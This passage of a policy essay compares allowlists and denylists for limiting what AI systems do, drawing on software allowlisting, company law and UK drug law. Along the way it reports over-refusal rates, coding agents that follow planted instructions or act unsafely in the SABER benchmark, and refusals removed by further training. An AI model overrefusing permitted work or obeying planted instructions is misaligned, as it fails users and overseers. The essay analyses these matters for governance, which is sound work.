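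Lei and colleagues combine the error rates into a single score, the harmonic mean of the share of permitted questions accepted (AR) and the average share of off-topic questions refused (RR):

OS = 2 × AR × RR / (AR + RR).

Mistral scores 80 on this measure and Llama-3.3 scores 54, but Llama-3.3 can still be the better choice. Suppose a bank's assistant gets 10,000 questions a day, of which 500 are plainly off-topic and none are disguised. At the rates in the table, Mistral would turn away about 2,550 customers with proper questions and answer hardly any off-topic ones. Llama-3.3 would turn away 36 customers and answer about 150 off-topic questions. Mistral would be the better choice only if answering an off-topic question did more than about 17 times as much harm as turning away a customer, and answering a question about physics plainly doesn't do that much harm.

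Reminding a model to focus on its system prompt sometimes helps. When the researchers added a sentence doing this after each question, Llama-3.3 refused 85% of disguised questions instead of 4%, and its wrong refusals rose only from 0.4% to 1.7%. The same sentence made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse 43% of permitted questions, up from 3%. With Mistral, it slightly reduced wrong refusals in English but raised them from 33% to 81% in Hindi, a problem that a bank testing only in English would have missed.

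The test is easier than real life because it includes hardly any borderline requests, which cause most of the trouble with allowlists. A chemistry exam question is clearly unrelated to booking a medical appointment, and the researchers kept a permitted question only if three people all agreed that it belonged. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

A model may answer an off-topic physics question because it is harmless and still refuse to reveal a customer's balance. I therefore think Lei and colleagues go too far when they argue that an agent which answers a forbidden but harmless question has lost control, and that this points to weaknesses elsewhere. Their results measure how often models stray from their subject, so a deployer worried about account details needs to test for that separately.

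### Does training work better than instructions?

A deployer can also train the model to keep to its list. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, compared several ways of doing this on small models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters. They divided tasks from public datasets, such as summarising news or judging whether a film review is positive, into those the model should accept and those it should reject. They then tested the models on both kinds, and on other tasks not used in training.

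The simplest method was a system prompt. The second, fine-tuning, trained the model further on examples that paired accepted tasks with proper answers and rejected tasks with "I cannot answer that." The third, preference training, used the same material but showed the model a better and a worse response to each request. The fourth, a probe, left the model unchanged and used a small separate program, trained to accept or reject requests based on the model's internal activity.

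The last method, circuit breakers, changes the model's internal activity. Training pushes the activity pattern for rejected requests as far as possible from the original, while keeping the patterns for accepted requests almost the same. The model then usually can't give a sensible answer to a rejected request. When asked to write a letter to a younger self, a model limited to judging sentiment kept repeating "words TV". This counts as a refusal in the experiment, but a customer would probably think the model was malfunctioning.

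The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model allowed to do six kinds of language task. The researchers trained it to reject requests to do mathematics or run programs.

| Method | Permitted tasks refused | Tasks rejected in training but accepted | Other unlisted tasks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10% | 30% | 58% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 5% | 72% |
| Preference training | 1% | 0% | 46% |
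| Circuit breakers | 10% | 0% | 21% |
| Probe | 19% | 0% | 9% |

After fine-tuning, the model handled the tasks it had trained on almost perfectly. But it accepted 72% of the unlisted tasks it had not trained on, more than with a system prompt alone. The intended allowlist worked much more like a denylist, because the model had learned to refuse the tasks marked as rejected in training and treated most others as permitted.

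The probe and circuit breakers came closer than fine-tuning to refusing by default, but they also refused more permitted tasks. When the researchers reversed the experiment and permitted only mathematics and running programs, circuit breakers accepted 4% of the other unlisted tasks and the probe 7%, compared with 48% after fine-tuning. The probe refused 4% of permitted tasks, while circuit breakers and the system prompt alone each refused 16%.

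Fine-tuning worked much better when the rejected examples were more varied. This is rather discouraging for a general-purpose model, because its trainers have to imagine a good range of unlisted uses, which an allowlist was supposed to make unnecessary. That effort may be reasonable for a narrow product. Yunis and colleagues also found that models could learn quite fine distinctions, such as summarising news but nothing else, particularly if the training included other kinds of summary as examples to reject.

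These figures are rough. The "other unlisted tasks" came from only two categories, question answering and a mixture of general requests, and the results often varied widely between the two. The models were also tiny by current standards. Larger models generally did better, but the largest one tested had 8 billion parameters.

A more drastic option is to remove the unwanted abilities from the model. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) discusses two obstacles to this. Skills can depend on other skills (hierarchy), and a single skill can be spread across a network rather than confined to one removable part (nonlocality). For example, removing a tax assistant's ability to do the arithmetic for a football table might also make it worse at totalling receipts.

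### What about requests close to the line?

Medical advice is a harder test than exam questions because permitted and forbidden answers can draw on the same knowledge. In the United States, some software that helps clinicians make decisions counts as a medical device and needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). As of 2024, the FDA had not authorised any language model for this purpose. In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) instructed two popular models to stay within the FDA's guidelines, then gave them a range of clinical scenarios. Both models readily gave the kind of advice that only an authorised device may give.

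The researchers tested whether they could get the models to break the rule, so their result does not show how often this would happen in an ordinary clinic. It does suggest that telling a model to follow a rule based on a legal category is much less reliable than telling it to talk only about banking. Most people could recognise a question about banking, but deciding when medical information becomes the output of a device takes some legal knowledge.

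Agents can also do damage while working on a permitted task. *SABER* (2026) tests coding agents in realistic software projects. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest score on the main measure of unsafe behaviour, at 54.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 63.9%, and most open models scored between 70% and 80%. The agents rarely refused before they began to do something unsafe.

The agent's misunderstanding of its task caused 47.7% of the harmful runs. Another 25.4% came from following instructions that someone had planted in the project, and 25.1% from complying with a harmful request. An allowlist of tasks might help with the harmful requests, but it can't do much about an agent that tries to carry out a permitted task and gets it wrong. A benchmark's scenarios are not a sample of everyday work, so these percentages don't measure the risk in a programmer's daily use. They do come from 2026 models, though, so the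 problem can't easily be dismissed as one that only older models have.

### Filters that learn from both lists

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are filters that decide what is allowed, instead of leaving that decision to the model. Anthropic trains them on written descriptions of both permitted and prohibited content and uses them for a few very dangerous subjects, such as chemical weapons.

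This is still a denylist despite its descriptions of permitted content, because the classifier lets through requests that neither set of descriptions covers. The descriptions of permitted content show where the prohibited content stops. A classifier that had seen only descriptions of chemical weapons might block a question about cleaning a swimming pool, but one that has also seen descriptions of ordinary chemistry is more likely to tell them apart.

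In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. In the earlier illustration, a 2,000-entry allowlist that covered 78% of requests refused the other 22%, nearly 60 times that increase. The comparison is crude, since the first figure was measured and the second rests on an invented distribution. But a filter for a few subjects has far less to refuse than a list that must name everything people may do, and better engineering would not remove that difference.

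The filters also make the model more expensive to run. The 2025 version increased the computing needed by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares four designs, including the older one, which used separate classifiers for the user's input and the model's output. The newest design was the most robust of the four and the cheapest to run. Its first stage is a simple probe of the model's internal activity, and its second combines a probe with a separate classifier that examines the whole exchange.

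Checking requests in two stages can save a lot of computing. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first check adds 1% to the computing a request needs and passes 5% of requests to a second check that adds 50%. The average extra computing is 1% + 0.05 × 50% = 3.5%. The saving depends on the first check clearing most harmless requests, which is easy when nearly all requests are unrelated to the prohibited subject. The same arrangement could enforce a bank's allowlist with little extra computing if most customers asked about banking. It would save much less for a general assistant with a list of 2,000 tasks, because the first check would have to recognise all of them.

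## What happened when other fields listed what is permitted?

Other fields have used lists of what is permitted for decades, though a general assistant with a list of 2,000 permitted tasks would be new. Many organisations let only approved programs run on their computers. English law once confined each company to the businesses named in its founding document, until Parliament reversed the default. The UK moved in the opposite direction on drugs in 2016, when it banned the supply of almost everything that affects the mind, apart from a list of exemptions.

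### Letting only approved programs run

Application allowlisting applies the principle of fail-safe defaults to software, so a computer runs only the programs on an approved list. NIST, the US standards agency, gives advice on the method in *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015).

The list needs some way to identify approved programs. It can allow everything in a particular folder, but then anyone who can save a file there can run it. It can allow programs by file name, but an attacker can copy the name. It can also allow programs by publisher, using the digital signature that shows where a program came from. The most exact method is to list each program's cryptographic hash, a code computed from the file's contents, because changing the file changes the hash.

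More exact allowlists take more work to maintain. Suppose a firm uses 300 programs, each updated once a month. A list of hashes needs at least 3,600 new entries a year, which would take 300 hours at five minutes each. A list of the programs' 60 publishers might need only a few changes a year, but it permits everything those companies have signed, including old versions with known security holes.

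Updating the list slowly can also be dangerous, because software updates often repair security holes that attackers already know about, and a strict list may block the repaired version as unknown software. Sedgewick and colleagues explain that most products therefore let an administrator name trusted updaters, such as the service that installs patches, and automatically add whatever they install to the list. The firm then approves the sources that may add programs instead of approving each program.

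A firm can build its first list by scanning a newly installed computer. If it scans one already in use, it may approve malware. Sedgewick and colleagues also recommend starting in audit mode, in which the computer logs unlisted programs but still runs them, so the firm can see what the list would block before employees lose access to anything. The firm with the tax assistant could do the same with a month of customers' requests.

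Sedgewick and colleagues say that allowlisting can stop unknown malware significantly better than antivirus software, because attackers increasingly tailor malware to their targets. This is an expert judgement rather than a measurement, but the reasoning is sound, since the computer can refuse a program without recognising it as harmful. The main cost is paying trained staff to maintain the list. A product that takes more work to run may still be cheaper in the long run if it prevents enough incidents.

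NIST's guide strongly recommends the method for machines at high risk of attack, and it is easy to use on a public kiosk that runs only a web browser. It generally isn't feasible on home and small-office computers that nobody manages centrally. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2022) has nevertheless published an example for small businesses, in which a Microsoft reputation service determines which programs are safe. If the service blocks a program the business depends on, the owner can approve it explicitly.

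### Approved programs that run other code

An allowlist that trusts Microsoft as a publisher permits the programs that Microsoft has signed, and some of those programs are made to run other people's code. An attacker who can't start a malicious program directly can give it to one of these programs as input. The allowlist permits the approved program, as intended, and that program then runs the malicious code.

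Microsoft therefore publishes a denylist alongside its allowlisting tool. In *Microsoft recommended block rules* (2019), the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security urged administrators to test the denylist and block any listed programs they weren't using. BornCity's *Windows Defender Application Control* (2022) describes a version from that year, which Microsoft compiled with members of the security community. One entry is a compiler that turns source code into a working web application. Microsoft recommends blocking the listed programs unless an organisation specifically needs them, so a company that develops web applications may have to allow the compiler despite the security risk.

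Scripts cause the same difficulty, because an interpreter has to run them. According to Sedgewick and colleagues, some allowlisting products can permit or block scripts only as a whole class, generally by blocking the interpreter. A firm that needs one harmless script must then permit every script in the same language. Better products check each script separately, which closes the gap but adds entries to maintain.

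The extra denylist covers only programs that somebody has already found a way to abuse, but it is still worth having because it is much shorter than a list of all malware. Australia's Essential Eight, a set of government security measures with three maturity levels, requires an allowlist on workstations at every level. According to Microsoft, only the upper two levels also require the block rules. *Windows Defender application control*, a model design from the Australian Signals Directorate, permits programs by publisher and folder, automatically approves centrally installed software, and applies Microsoft's block rules on top.

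### How companies escaped their lists

In 1875 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided *Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company v Riche*. The company's founding memorandum listed its purposes as making, selling and hiring out railway carriages and similar equipment. The company agreed to finance a railway in Belgium and then backed out, and Riche sued. The Lords held that the contract was void because it fell outside the listed purposes, and that even a unanimous shareholder vote could not have made it valid. *The Doctrine of Ultra Vires* (Goldenberg, 1975) quotes the court's view that "nothing shall be done beyond that ambit", meaning the company's list.

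There were sensible reasons for the rule, called ultra vires ("beyond the powers"). Investors could see what kind of business their money would fund, and lenders had some assurance that the company wouldn't waste its assets on something else. The courts also applied the rule with some flexibility. In 1880 the Lords accepted that a company could do whatever was reasonably incidental to its objects, such as, presumably, a carriage maker renting an office, even if the memorandum didn't mention it.

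Companies responded by writing longer lists. The Cohen Committee's *Report of the Committee on Company Law Amendment* (1945), an official review of British company law, explains that they did so partly to avoid having to ask a court for permission to change the list later. According to *Secretarial practice*, an old handbook, a company that wanted a change had to pass a special resolution and petition the court, which checked that the people affected had received notice. Creditors entitled to object had to agree or be paid. Listing every business the company might conceivably enter was much easier.

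Judges tried to limit this practice by treating the first few entries as the company's real business and the later ones as ways to pursue it. Drafters then added a clause stating that every entry was independent of the others. In *Cotman v Brougham* (1918), the House of Lords upheld such a clause for a rubber and tobacco company that had underwritten shares in an oil company.

The last step was an entry that let the directors decide. In the 1966 *Bell Houses* case, the Court of Appeal upheld a clause that permitted any business the directors honestly believed the company could carry on advantageously alongside its existing one. A year later a Canadian court went further and, according to Goldenberg, allowed a business unconnected with what the company had done before. A simple majority of the board could now authorise an unlisted business, which even all the shareholders together could not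 do under the 1875 decision. The directors' clause works like the entry "do what the letter asks" on a tax assistant's allowlist.

Companies that hadn't written such broad lists could still use the rule to avoid paying people. Goldenberg describes a firm of gown makers that moved into veneered panels, which its memorandum did not cover. A supplier who didn't know this delivered coke fuel to the panel factory. The court held the contract void because the memorandum was a public document, so the law assumed the supplier knew its contents. The supplier had broken no rule and had no practical reason to read the memorandum before making the sale.

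In 1945 the Cohen Committee called the rule an "illusory protection for the shareholders" and a trap for outsiders. It recommended giving companies the same powers as an individual in their dealings with other people. Parliament made objects easier to change in 1948 but kept the rule. It partly abolished the rule in 1972 to protect outsiders, according to Estates Gazette's *Companies and ultra vires*. The default changed only with the *Companies Act 2006*, in which section 31 makes a company's objects unrestricted unless its articles restrict them. Reed Smith's *Remember the memorandum* (2017) notes that this applies to companies formed from October 2009, and that older companies still had to work out what their lists meant.

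Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, lets a company state its purpose as "any lawful act or activity". The wording is close to the "all lawful purposes" that the Pentagon demanded from Anthropic.

Some companies still have lists of objects. The official notes to the *Companies Act 2006* (2006) explain that charities must restrict their objects and that other companies may choose to. Directors must respect these limits, but the limits have little effect on outsiders unless the company is a charity. An employee who sells fuel to a gown maker can now expect the bill to be paid, and the shareholders can take up any breach with the directors.

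British Columbia replaced its allowlist with a short denylist in 1973. A company there gained the powers of a natural person, with exceptions for railways, insurance, trust business and clubs. Some exceptions were conditional. For example, a company could operate as a club if the attorney-general authorised it in writing. Goldenberg objects that the exceptions still limit what a company is legally able to do, so an innocent customer could again find a contract void. One alternative Goldenberg discusses is to dissolve a company that enters a prohibited business but preserve the rights other people have acquired, so that the penalty falls on whoever broke the rule.

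### A ban on almost every mind-altering drug

The UK's main drug law, the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, is a denylist. When the government banned a substance, makers could change its chemistry slightly and sell the result as a "legal high", often openly in shops. The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 was supposed to end what the government called a game of "cat and mouse".

The UK's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 prohibits producing, supplying or importing any substance that can affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. That definition covers coffee and beer, so the Act exempts caffeine, alcohol, nicotine, food and medicines, along with drugs already controlled by the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971. Possession is an offence only in prisons and other places of custody. The result is an allowlist that applies only to psychoactive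 substances, which are illegal to sell for consumption unless they are exempt.

The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) found that open sales had largely ended. Police identified 332 retailers that had stopped selling the drugs and 31 specialist shops that had closed. Most seem to have complied without much pressure. Of the 28 police forces in England and Wales that answered a question about formal notices, 25 had issued none, and the other three had issued nine between them.

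| Measure | Before the Act | After the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Users who last obtained the drugs from a shop, England and Wales | 25% | 15% |
| UK websites selling them | 104 | 3 of these still active in the UK |
| New psychoactive substances in a year of Welsh test samples | 128 | 73 |
| Newly identified substances in a year of UK forensic tests | 8 | 8 |

Each row needs some caution. The later survey also asked about nitrous oxide, and 17 of the websites said they were moving to other EU countries. The Welsh project tested fewer samples after the Act, and control of many synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate cannabis, moved to the 1971 Act in December 2016. Even so, use among adults fell considerably, especially among those aged 16 to 24. The Home Office thinks the Act probably caused much of this fall, because overall drug use had not declined in the same way. Nobody can be certain, because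 a nationwide ban leaves no comparison group.

The drugs were still sold, but less visibly. Street dealers became the main source for many users, and sales on the dark web did not fall significantly. Use remained common in prisons. The drugs also became stronger, although potency was rising worldwide. In *Psychoactive substances act* (2018), the campaign group Transform called the results an "extensive failure", while the Home Office concluded that the Act had achieved most of its main aims. Transform is right that the trade moved and that new drugs kept appearing, but it gives too little weight to the fall in adult use.

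New drugs kept appearing even though chemists could no longer escape the Act by changing a molecule. One explanation in the review is that the 1971 Act carries heavier penalties, so it is still worth avoiding. Another is that makers sell worldwide and design drugs to avoid other countries' lists. Across Europe, newly reported substances fell from 98 in 2015 to 51 in 2017, a drop the EU's drugs agency attributed to controls in several countries and police action in China.

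The definition led to disputes in court. Some defendants argued that nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, was exempt because doctors use it as a medicine. The Court of Appeal decided that canisters made and sold purely for recreation were not medicinal products, so the legal status of the gas depends on its intended use. Others argued that nitrous oxide wasn't psychoactive within the meaning of the Act, or that laboratory tests didn't prove that synthetic cannabinoids were psychoactive. The courts rejected these arguments too. Prosecutors must still match a suspected drug to a reference sample, and a new compound needs its own tests.

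The two drug laws also interacted in an unexpected way, which shows why anyone who combines two lists has to check what each one exempts. In December 2016, the government's drug advisers recommended temporary bans under the 1971 Act for an opioid and several sedatives. A temporary ban would have exempted these drugs from the 2016 Act, but such bans don't cover possession, so possessing the drugs in prison would have become legal. The minister therefore rejected the recommendation. The government added the opioid and 16 sedatives to the permanent list in June 2017.

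By 2018 nobody had amended the exemptions, and the Home Office knew of no harm to the exempted trades. This is encouraging, but the ban might have prevented things that this evidence doesn't cover. For example, statistics about the coffee trade would not include a company that gave up on a harmless alternative to caffeine. The government later told Parliament that it had no plans to change either law substantially, according to Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes parliamentary answers.

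### What made the lists easy or hard to keep?

Much of the difference comes from how fast new items appear, whether people can tell the items apart, and whether someone can approve additions quickly.

| Items on the list | New items | Telling them apart | Approving additions | Default now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs on a managed computer | Constant, mostly updates | Exact, by hash | Fast, often automatic | Refuse |
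| Businesses of a UK company | Rare | Hard at the edges | Slow while a court had to agree | Permit |
| Psychoactive drugs in the UK | About one a week in Europe in 2017 | Laboratory tests, with some disputes | Untested, as nobody had added any by 2018 | Refuse |
| Uses of an open AI assistant | Constant | Hard nearly everywhere | Slow if a person must decide | Permit |

The first and third features combine in a simple way. If r new items arrive each day and each takes d days to assess, the average number awaiting a decision is

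W = r × d.

The firm with 3,600 software updates a year receives about ten a day. If its staff take three days to approve each one, about 30 are waiting at any time, some of them urgent repairs. A trusted updater nearly eliminates the queue. In 2014, Europe recorded 101 new psychoactive substances. If each took a year to assess, about 100 would be awaiting a decision at any time. Dealers could lawfully sell all of them in the meantime under a denylist, but none under the 2016 Act.

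For an open assistant, the approval queue could be very long. If people thought of 1,000 new kinds of use a day and each took a week to approve, 7,000 would be waiting, most of them probably harmless. The developer could approve them automatically, as the updater does with patches, but only with software that could reliably tell which uses were safe, and a developer with such software would have little need for the list.

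Delay explains only part of what happened to companies. A company that entered a new business once every ten years and waited six months for a court to approve it would spend only 5% of its time waiting. The second feature did more damage, because people who dealt with a company could not easily tell whether a contract fell within its objects. Companies also wrote their own lists, and adding another paragraph cost them almost nothing.

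The features don't account for how much people lose when a list refuses something new. The exemptions for drugs could stay the same for years because the government saw little value in drugs that nobody had invented yet. It could hardly see so little value in new businesses, and an AI developer could hardly see so little in new uses for its model.

### Where the comparisons with AI break down

A hash identifies a program file exactly, but requests to a chatbot have no such identifier. A general-purpose model also resembles an interpreter more than an ordinary program, since the user's instructions determine what it does. Microsoft can list the approved programs that run other code and recommend blocking them, but a developer can't block a chatbot's ability to follow instructions without removing the product.

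In company law, judges had months to examine a single contract and heard lawyers argue both sides, whereas a chatbot has to decide within seconds, often without knowing who is asking. A void contract could also ruin an innocent supplier, while a chatbot's refusal mostly inconveniences the person who made the request. But a developer whose customers could use its model only for listed tasks would have as much reason as any Victorian company to list everything it could think of.

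A laboratory has to establish only once that a compound is psychoactive, because the result applies to every gram of it, but testing one answer from a model reveals much less about the next. Most of what a chatbot writes also has both good and bad uses, which is unusual among drugs, though nitrous oxide is used both medically and recreationally.

The drug law is a closer match for narrow classes of AI use in which people want very little of what the list leaves out. The EU's ban on nudifiers, which has a list of exceptions, is similar in form and may have a similar side effect. Some drug buyers turned from shops to street dealers, and people whose requests a hosted image generator blocks can download a model with its safeguards removed.

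## Which kind of list could a law on bounded AI require?

Lawmakers drafting a law on bounded AI would have to decide who writes the list and what its entries describe. Victorian companies wrote their own lists of permitted businesses, while Parliament wrote the list of substances exempt from the UK's 2016 drug ban. The main proposals for bounding AI limit what a system can do or how far its effects can spread, and hardly mention tasks.

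### What the proposals would limit

In 2024, the campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan to stop anyone building superintelligence (AI smarter than humans across a general range of tasks) for at least 20 years. One of its conditions is "no unbounded AIs", which two ControlAI policy papers explain slightly differently. *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025) would bar anyone from developing or deploying AI systems "unless a robust safety case can be made regarding their capabilities of concern". A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* describes safety cases as "robust arguments for why the AI won't use the capabilities of concern".

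Under the second wording, a developer may build a model that is able to help design a pathogen if the developer can show that the model won't do so. The first wording leaves open whether the developer must show that the model is unable to help. A statute would have to specify which of these the developer must show.

In the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, ControlAI's founder explains the idea by comparing AI development with bridge building. Engineers calculate how much weight a bridge will bear before they build it, whereas AI developers train a model first and may still be discovering what it can do a year later. Miotti wants developers to be able to state, before deployment, what a system will and won't be able to do under given conditions. Doing so is easy for a model that looks for cancer in medical images, and fairly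 easy for AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins.

For a general system, Miotti would require the developer to show only that it lacks dangerous or illegal capabilities, such as the ability to help develop biological weapons, and would let the developer choose the method. One acceptable method would be to show that the training data contained no chemistry and that the model had not worked any out from other text. Developers can check the training data against records, but nobody has a reliable way to show what the model has not worked out.

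*Bounded AI might be viable*, a 2025 post from the research group Convergence Analysis, focuses more on where effects occur. A bounded system may have large effects, but only within a chosen domain, and even there it must obey constraints that prevent serious damage. A system is unbounded if nobody can justify an upper limit on its capabilities that would rule out catastrophe. The post excludes some domains because people understand them poorly and the possible damage is large. Automating AI safety research is one example, though some of its subtasks might qualify as bounded.

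A domain works like a single, very broad entry on an allowlist. As with other entries, its boundaries can be unclear, though "protein folding" is much clearer than "office work". A system can also have effects outside its domain without doing anything further, as when a chemist uses a predicted protein structure to make a toxin.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes closing the "gates" to AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. If each property is either high or not, there are eight possible profiles, and the proposal targets only one. It allows a superhuman protein predictor because the system is narrow, and a clever general assistant if it acts only under close human direction. The Future of Life Institute recommends risk tiers based on the same properties, with stricter standards for higher tiers. But all three properties come in degrees, so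 a regulator would need a cut-off for each and a way to measure it.

In the governance chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre doubts that capability limits alone could support an international agreement, because the limits must be hard and as unambiguous as possible, and limiting the capabilities of unpredictable software worldwide looks virtually impossible. He therefore proposes caps on the computing power used to train and run models. Developers of systems with all three properties would also face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they had been careful. Safe harbours would protect developers of more limited systems.

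None of these proposals contains a list of permitted tasks. The closest is ControlAI's "application licence", under which anyone building a product on a licensed model would declare the product's purposes and intended sectors. ControlAI wants to stop companies from developing a dangerous general-purpose model and then seeking approval for only one narrow use.

### What EU law makes developers declare

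The EU's AI Act also makes companies declare the purposes of their systems. Systems intended for certain sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, count as "high-risk" and must meet extra requirements. Classification depends largely on the intended purpose the provider states, so a provider of a general assistant might hope to avoid the requirements by not mentioning recruitment.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment on 19 May, would make that much harder. Under paragraph 11, providers should describe a system's functions and intended use unambiguously. Under paragraph 12, a general-purpose system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the provider's materials present the system as broadly applicable and don't consistently limit its application or exclude those uses. This applies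 especially where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

Suppose a firm advertises a writing assistant "for everything your office does". Page 14 of its terms excludes recruitment, but its website quotes a manager who used the assistant to shortlist applicants. Under paragraph 12, a bare exclusion is not enough when the overall presentation promotes the excluded use, so the assistant is high-risk. The firm could drop the quotation and exclude recruitment wherever it describes the product, which amounts to a denylist. Or it could sell the assistant only for taking minutes, which amounts to an allowlist with one entry. The draft allows either, as long as the firm is consistent.

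When the EU left nudifiers off its list of banned practices, the omission harmed the people whose photographs were altered. By contrast, a provider that forgets to exclude recruitment has to meet the high-risk requirements itself, so it has good reason to think hard about what its customers might do.

But the presumption covers only uses on the Act's high-risk list, so it does not address risks that the list omits. The European Commission can add entries by delegated act, without a new law, and the Act provides for an annual review. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The requirements for the listed uses have also been postponed to December 2027.

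Responsibility can also pass down the supply chain. A recruitment agency that turns a general assistant into a tool for ranking candidates may take on the provider's obligations, because it has changed the assistant's intended purpose. This is sensible because the agency knows how it is using the assistant, and the original developer may not.

EU data protection law has required stated purposes for much longer. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", and may not later process it in ways incompatible with those purposes. These rules are awkward for a developer that trains a general-purpose model on personal data, because it doesn't know what people will use the model for.

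France's data protection authority, the CNIL, accepts a coarser description when the eventual use is unclear. The developer must then state the type of model and its technically feasible functions and capabilities. "Developing a generative AI" is too vague, but "a language model that can answer questions, translate, summarise and write code" would probably do. Such a list would be nearly useless as an allowlist, like the single entry "write text". It is more useful for telling people why a company is processing their data, which is all that purpose limitation requires.

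### Rules for users and evidence about systems

A firm can write "for tax questions only" in the contract for its tax assistant. A customer who asks for a wedding speech then breaks the contract, but the assistant may still write the speech. Acceptable-use policies work like this. They don't bound the system's operation, and neither does a statement of intended purpose, which restrains the software even less.

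Under a bounded-operation law, the regulator would need evidence that the assistant won't write the speech. An official can read a contract without using the product, but to find out what the product does, the official needs access to it, a set of tests and some idea of how people will try to get round the limits.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes two arguments a developer could offer. In a "control argument", the developer concedes that the system could cause serious harm but maintains that restrictions prevent it. The developer must also show that nobody will remove the restrictions or steal the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. In an "intrinsic argument", the developer maintains that the system can't cause serious harm however people modify or use it.

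The same paper counts trained refusals as support for an intrinsic argument, which is too generous. Several studies have found that further training can remove refusals, so a model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may still be able to do so. A law that accepted refusals as proof that a capability was absent would approve models whose refusals a moderately skilled user could remove, at least if the weights were available for download.

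The law would also have to say whether it bounds models or systems. Convergence Analysis points out that a model's capabilities can grow when someone connects it to tools and shrink when someone monitors its output. The AI Act already has trouble with this distinction. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Act's definition of a serious incident focuses on systems, so it fits awkwardly with the rules for the most advanced models. The Commission had to explain in guidelines that a serious cybersecurity breach related to a model also counts as a serious incident.

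### The burden of proof

Suppose a law prohibits models that could help someone make a biological weapon, and a regulator who has tested a model thinks there is a 10% chance that it could. Even with the same list of prohibited capabilities, the developer can sell the model if the regulator must prove that it has this capability, but not if the developer must prove that it doesn't.

The burden of proof therefore determines whether a system is allowed by default. When the developer bears it, a denylist of capabilities works like an allowlist of systems, because no system may operate until someone has shown that it qualifies. ControlAI's condition works this way, since it prohibits systems that lack a safety case, including systems that may be harmless.

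The size of the burden depends on what counts as proof. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the steps of an "inability argument", an argument that a system is too weak to cause unacceptable outcomes. First, a red team, a group that thinks like attackers, works out how users or the AI could cause disaster if nothing restricted them. It then designs proxy tasks that the system would have to be able to do to carry out those plans. Finally, the developer trains the system on the proxy tasks and shows that it still fails at them.

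The argument also assumes that this training reliably brings out any ability the system has, that the system won't acquire the ability later, and that the red team is about as inventive as the people and systems it imitates. That makes six premises. If each is independently 95% likely to be true, the chance that all six are true is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. A regulator who wanted 99% overall would need each premise to be about 99.8% likely. The premises aren't independent and nobody can assign such exact figures, but the calculation shows how demanding "robust" could become as a requirement.

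Testing behaviour directly is no easier. If a system passes n random tests without a failure, a regulator can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/n. That confidence takes 3,000 clean tests for a rate below 1 in 1,000, and three million for a rate below one in a million. Even at one in a million, a product that handles 100 million requests a day could fail 100 times a day. The calculation also assumes random requests, which attackers don't send. Centre for Future Generations' *We have no Science of safe AI* adds that the generality of these models makes it hard to test their trustworthiness across all possible uses.

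A safety case may still be possible for a general-purpose model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one for a widely deployed model that people use in open-ended ways. The case sets several capability red lines and supports the claim that the model can't cause serious harm with evidence that it crosses none of them. The developer doesn't have to list what users will do. The sketch is only an illustration, and the paper doesn't claim that such a case would be sound, even for near-term systems.

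### Five ways to draft the rule

The table compares five rules that a legislature could adopt.

| Rule | What the developer writes | What a regulator can test | Who bears the risk of omissions | Could an open assistant comply today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list of tasks | Every permitted task | Refusal of sample tasks that are not on the list | Users, who lose harmless uses | Only with entries too broad to matter |
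| Red lines | Evidence that the system stays behind lines set by law | Attempts to make it cross a line | The public | Yes for some lines, no for others |
| Silence includes risky uses | Limits or exclusions, repeated in all its materials | The materials, and which uses are foreseeable | The developer | Yes, by excluding the uses or accepting extra duties |
| Capabilities the system must lack | A case that each one is absent | Proxy tasks, after training the system to do them | The public, if the law omits a capability | Weaker models might; the strongest probably could not |
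| Declared scope, with approval to widen it | The domain, tools and permissions | Behaviour inside and outside the scope, again after each change | The developer and users, who wait for approval | Yes, if the law accepts a broad scope |

A closed list of tasks is the strictest rule on paper, but developers would write the broadest entries the regulator accepted, as British companies did when the law confined them to their stated businesses. The regulator would therefore need the power to reject an entry such as "answer questions", and a standard for how narrow an entry must be.

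The law would also have to tolerate some mistakes, because even the best models accepted a few requests outside their subject in tests of whether they stayed on topic. A statute that required perfect refusal would ban even those models. Legislators could set a maximum error rate, but they would be uncomfortable writing "no more than 2% of prohibited answers" into law. A closed list suits a receipt scanner that can return only 12 categories, because an inspector can confirm the limit by reading ordinary code.

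### Where to draw red lines

Red lines are prohibitions that the legislature writes and that apply to every system. To prevent an outcome such as human extinction, the law has to name its precursors. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* argues that a ban on any AI that could cause extinction can't take effect in time, because nobody would be left to enforce it after the outcome occurred. Nuclear and missile controls define precursors with figures such as 8 kg of plutonium, or a missile that can carry 500 kg for 300 km.

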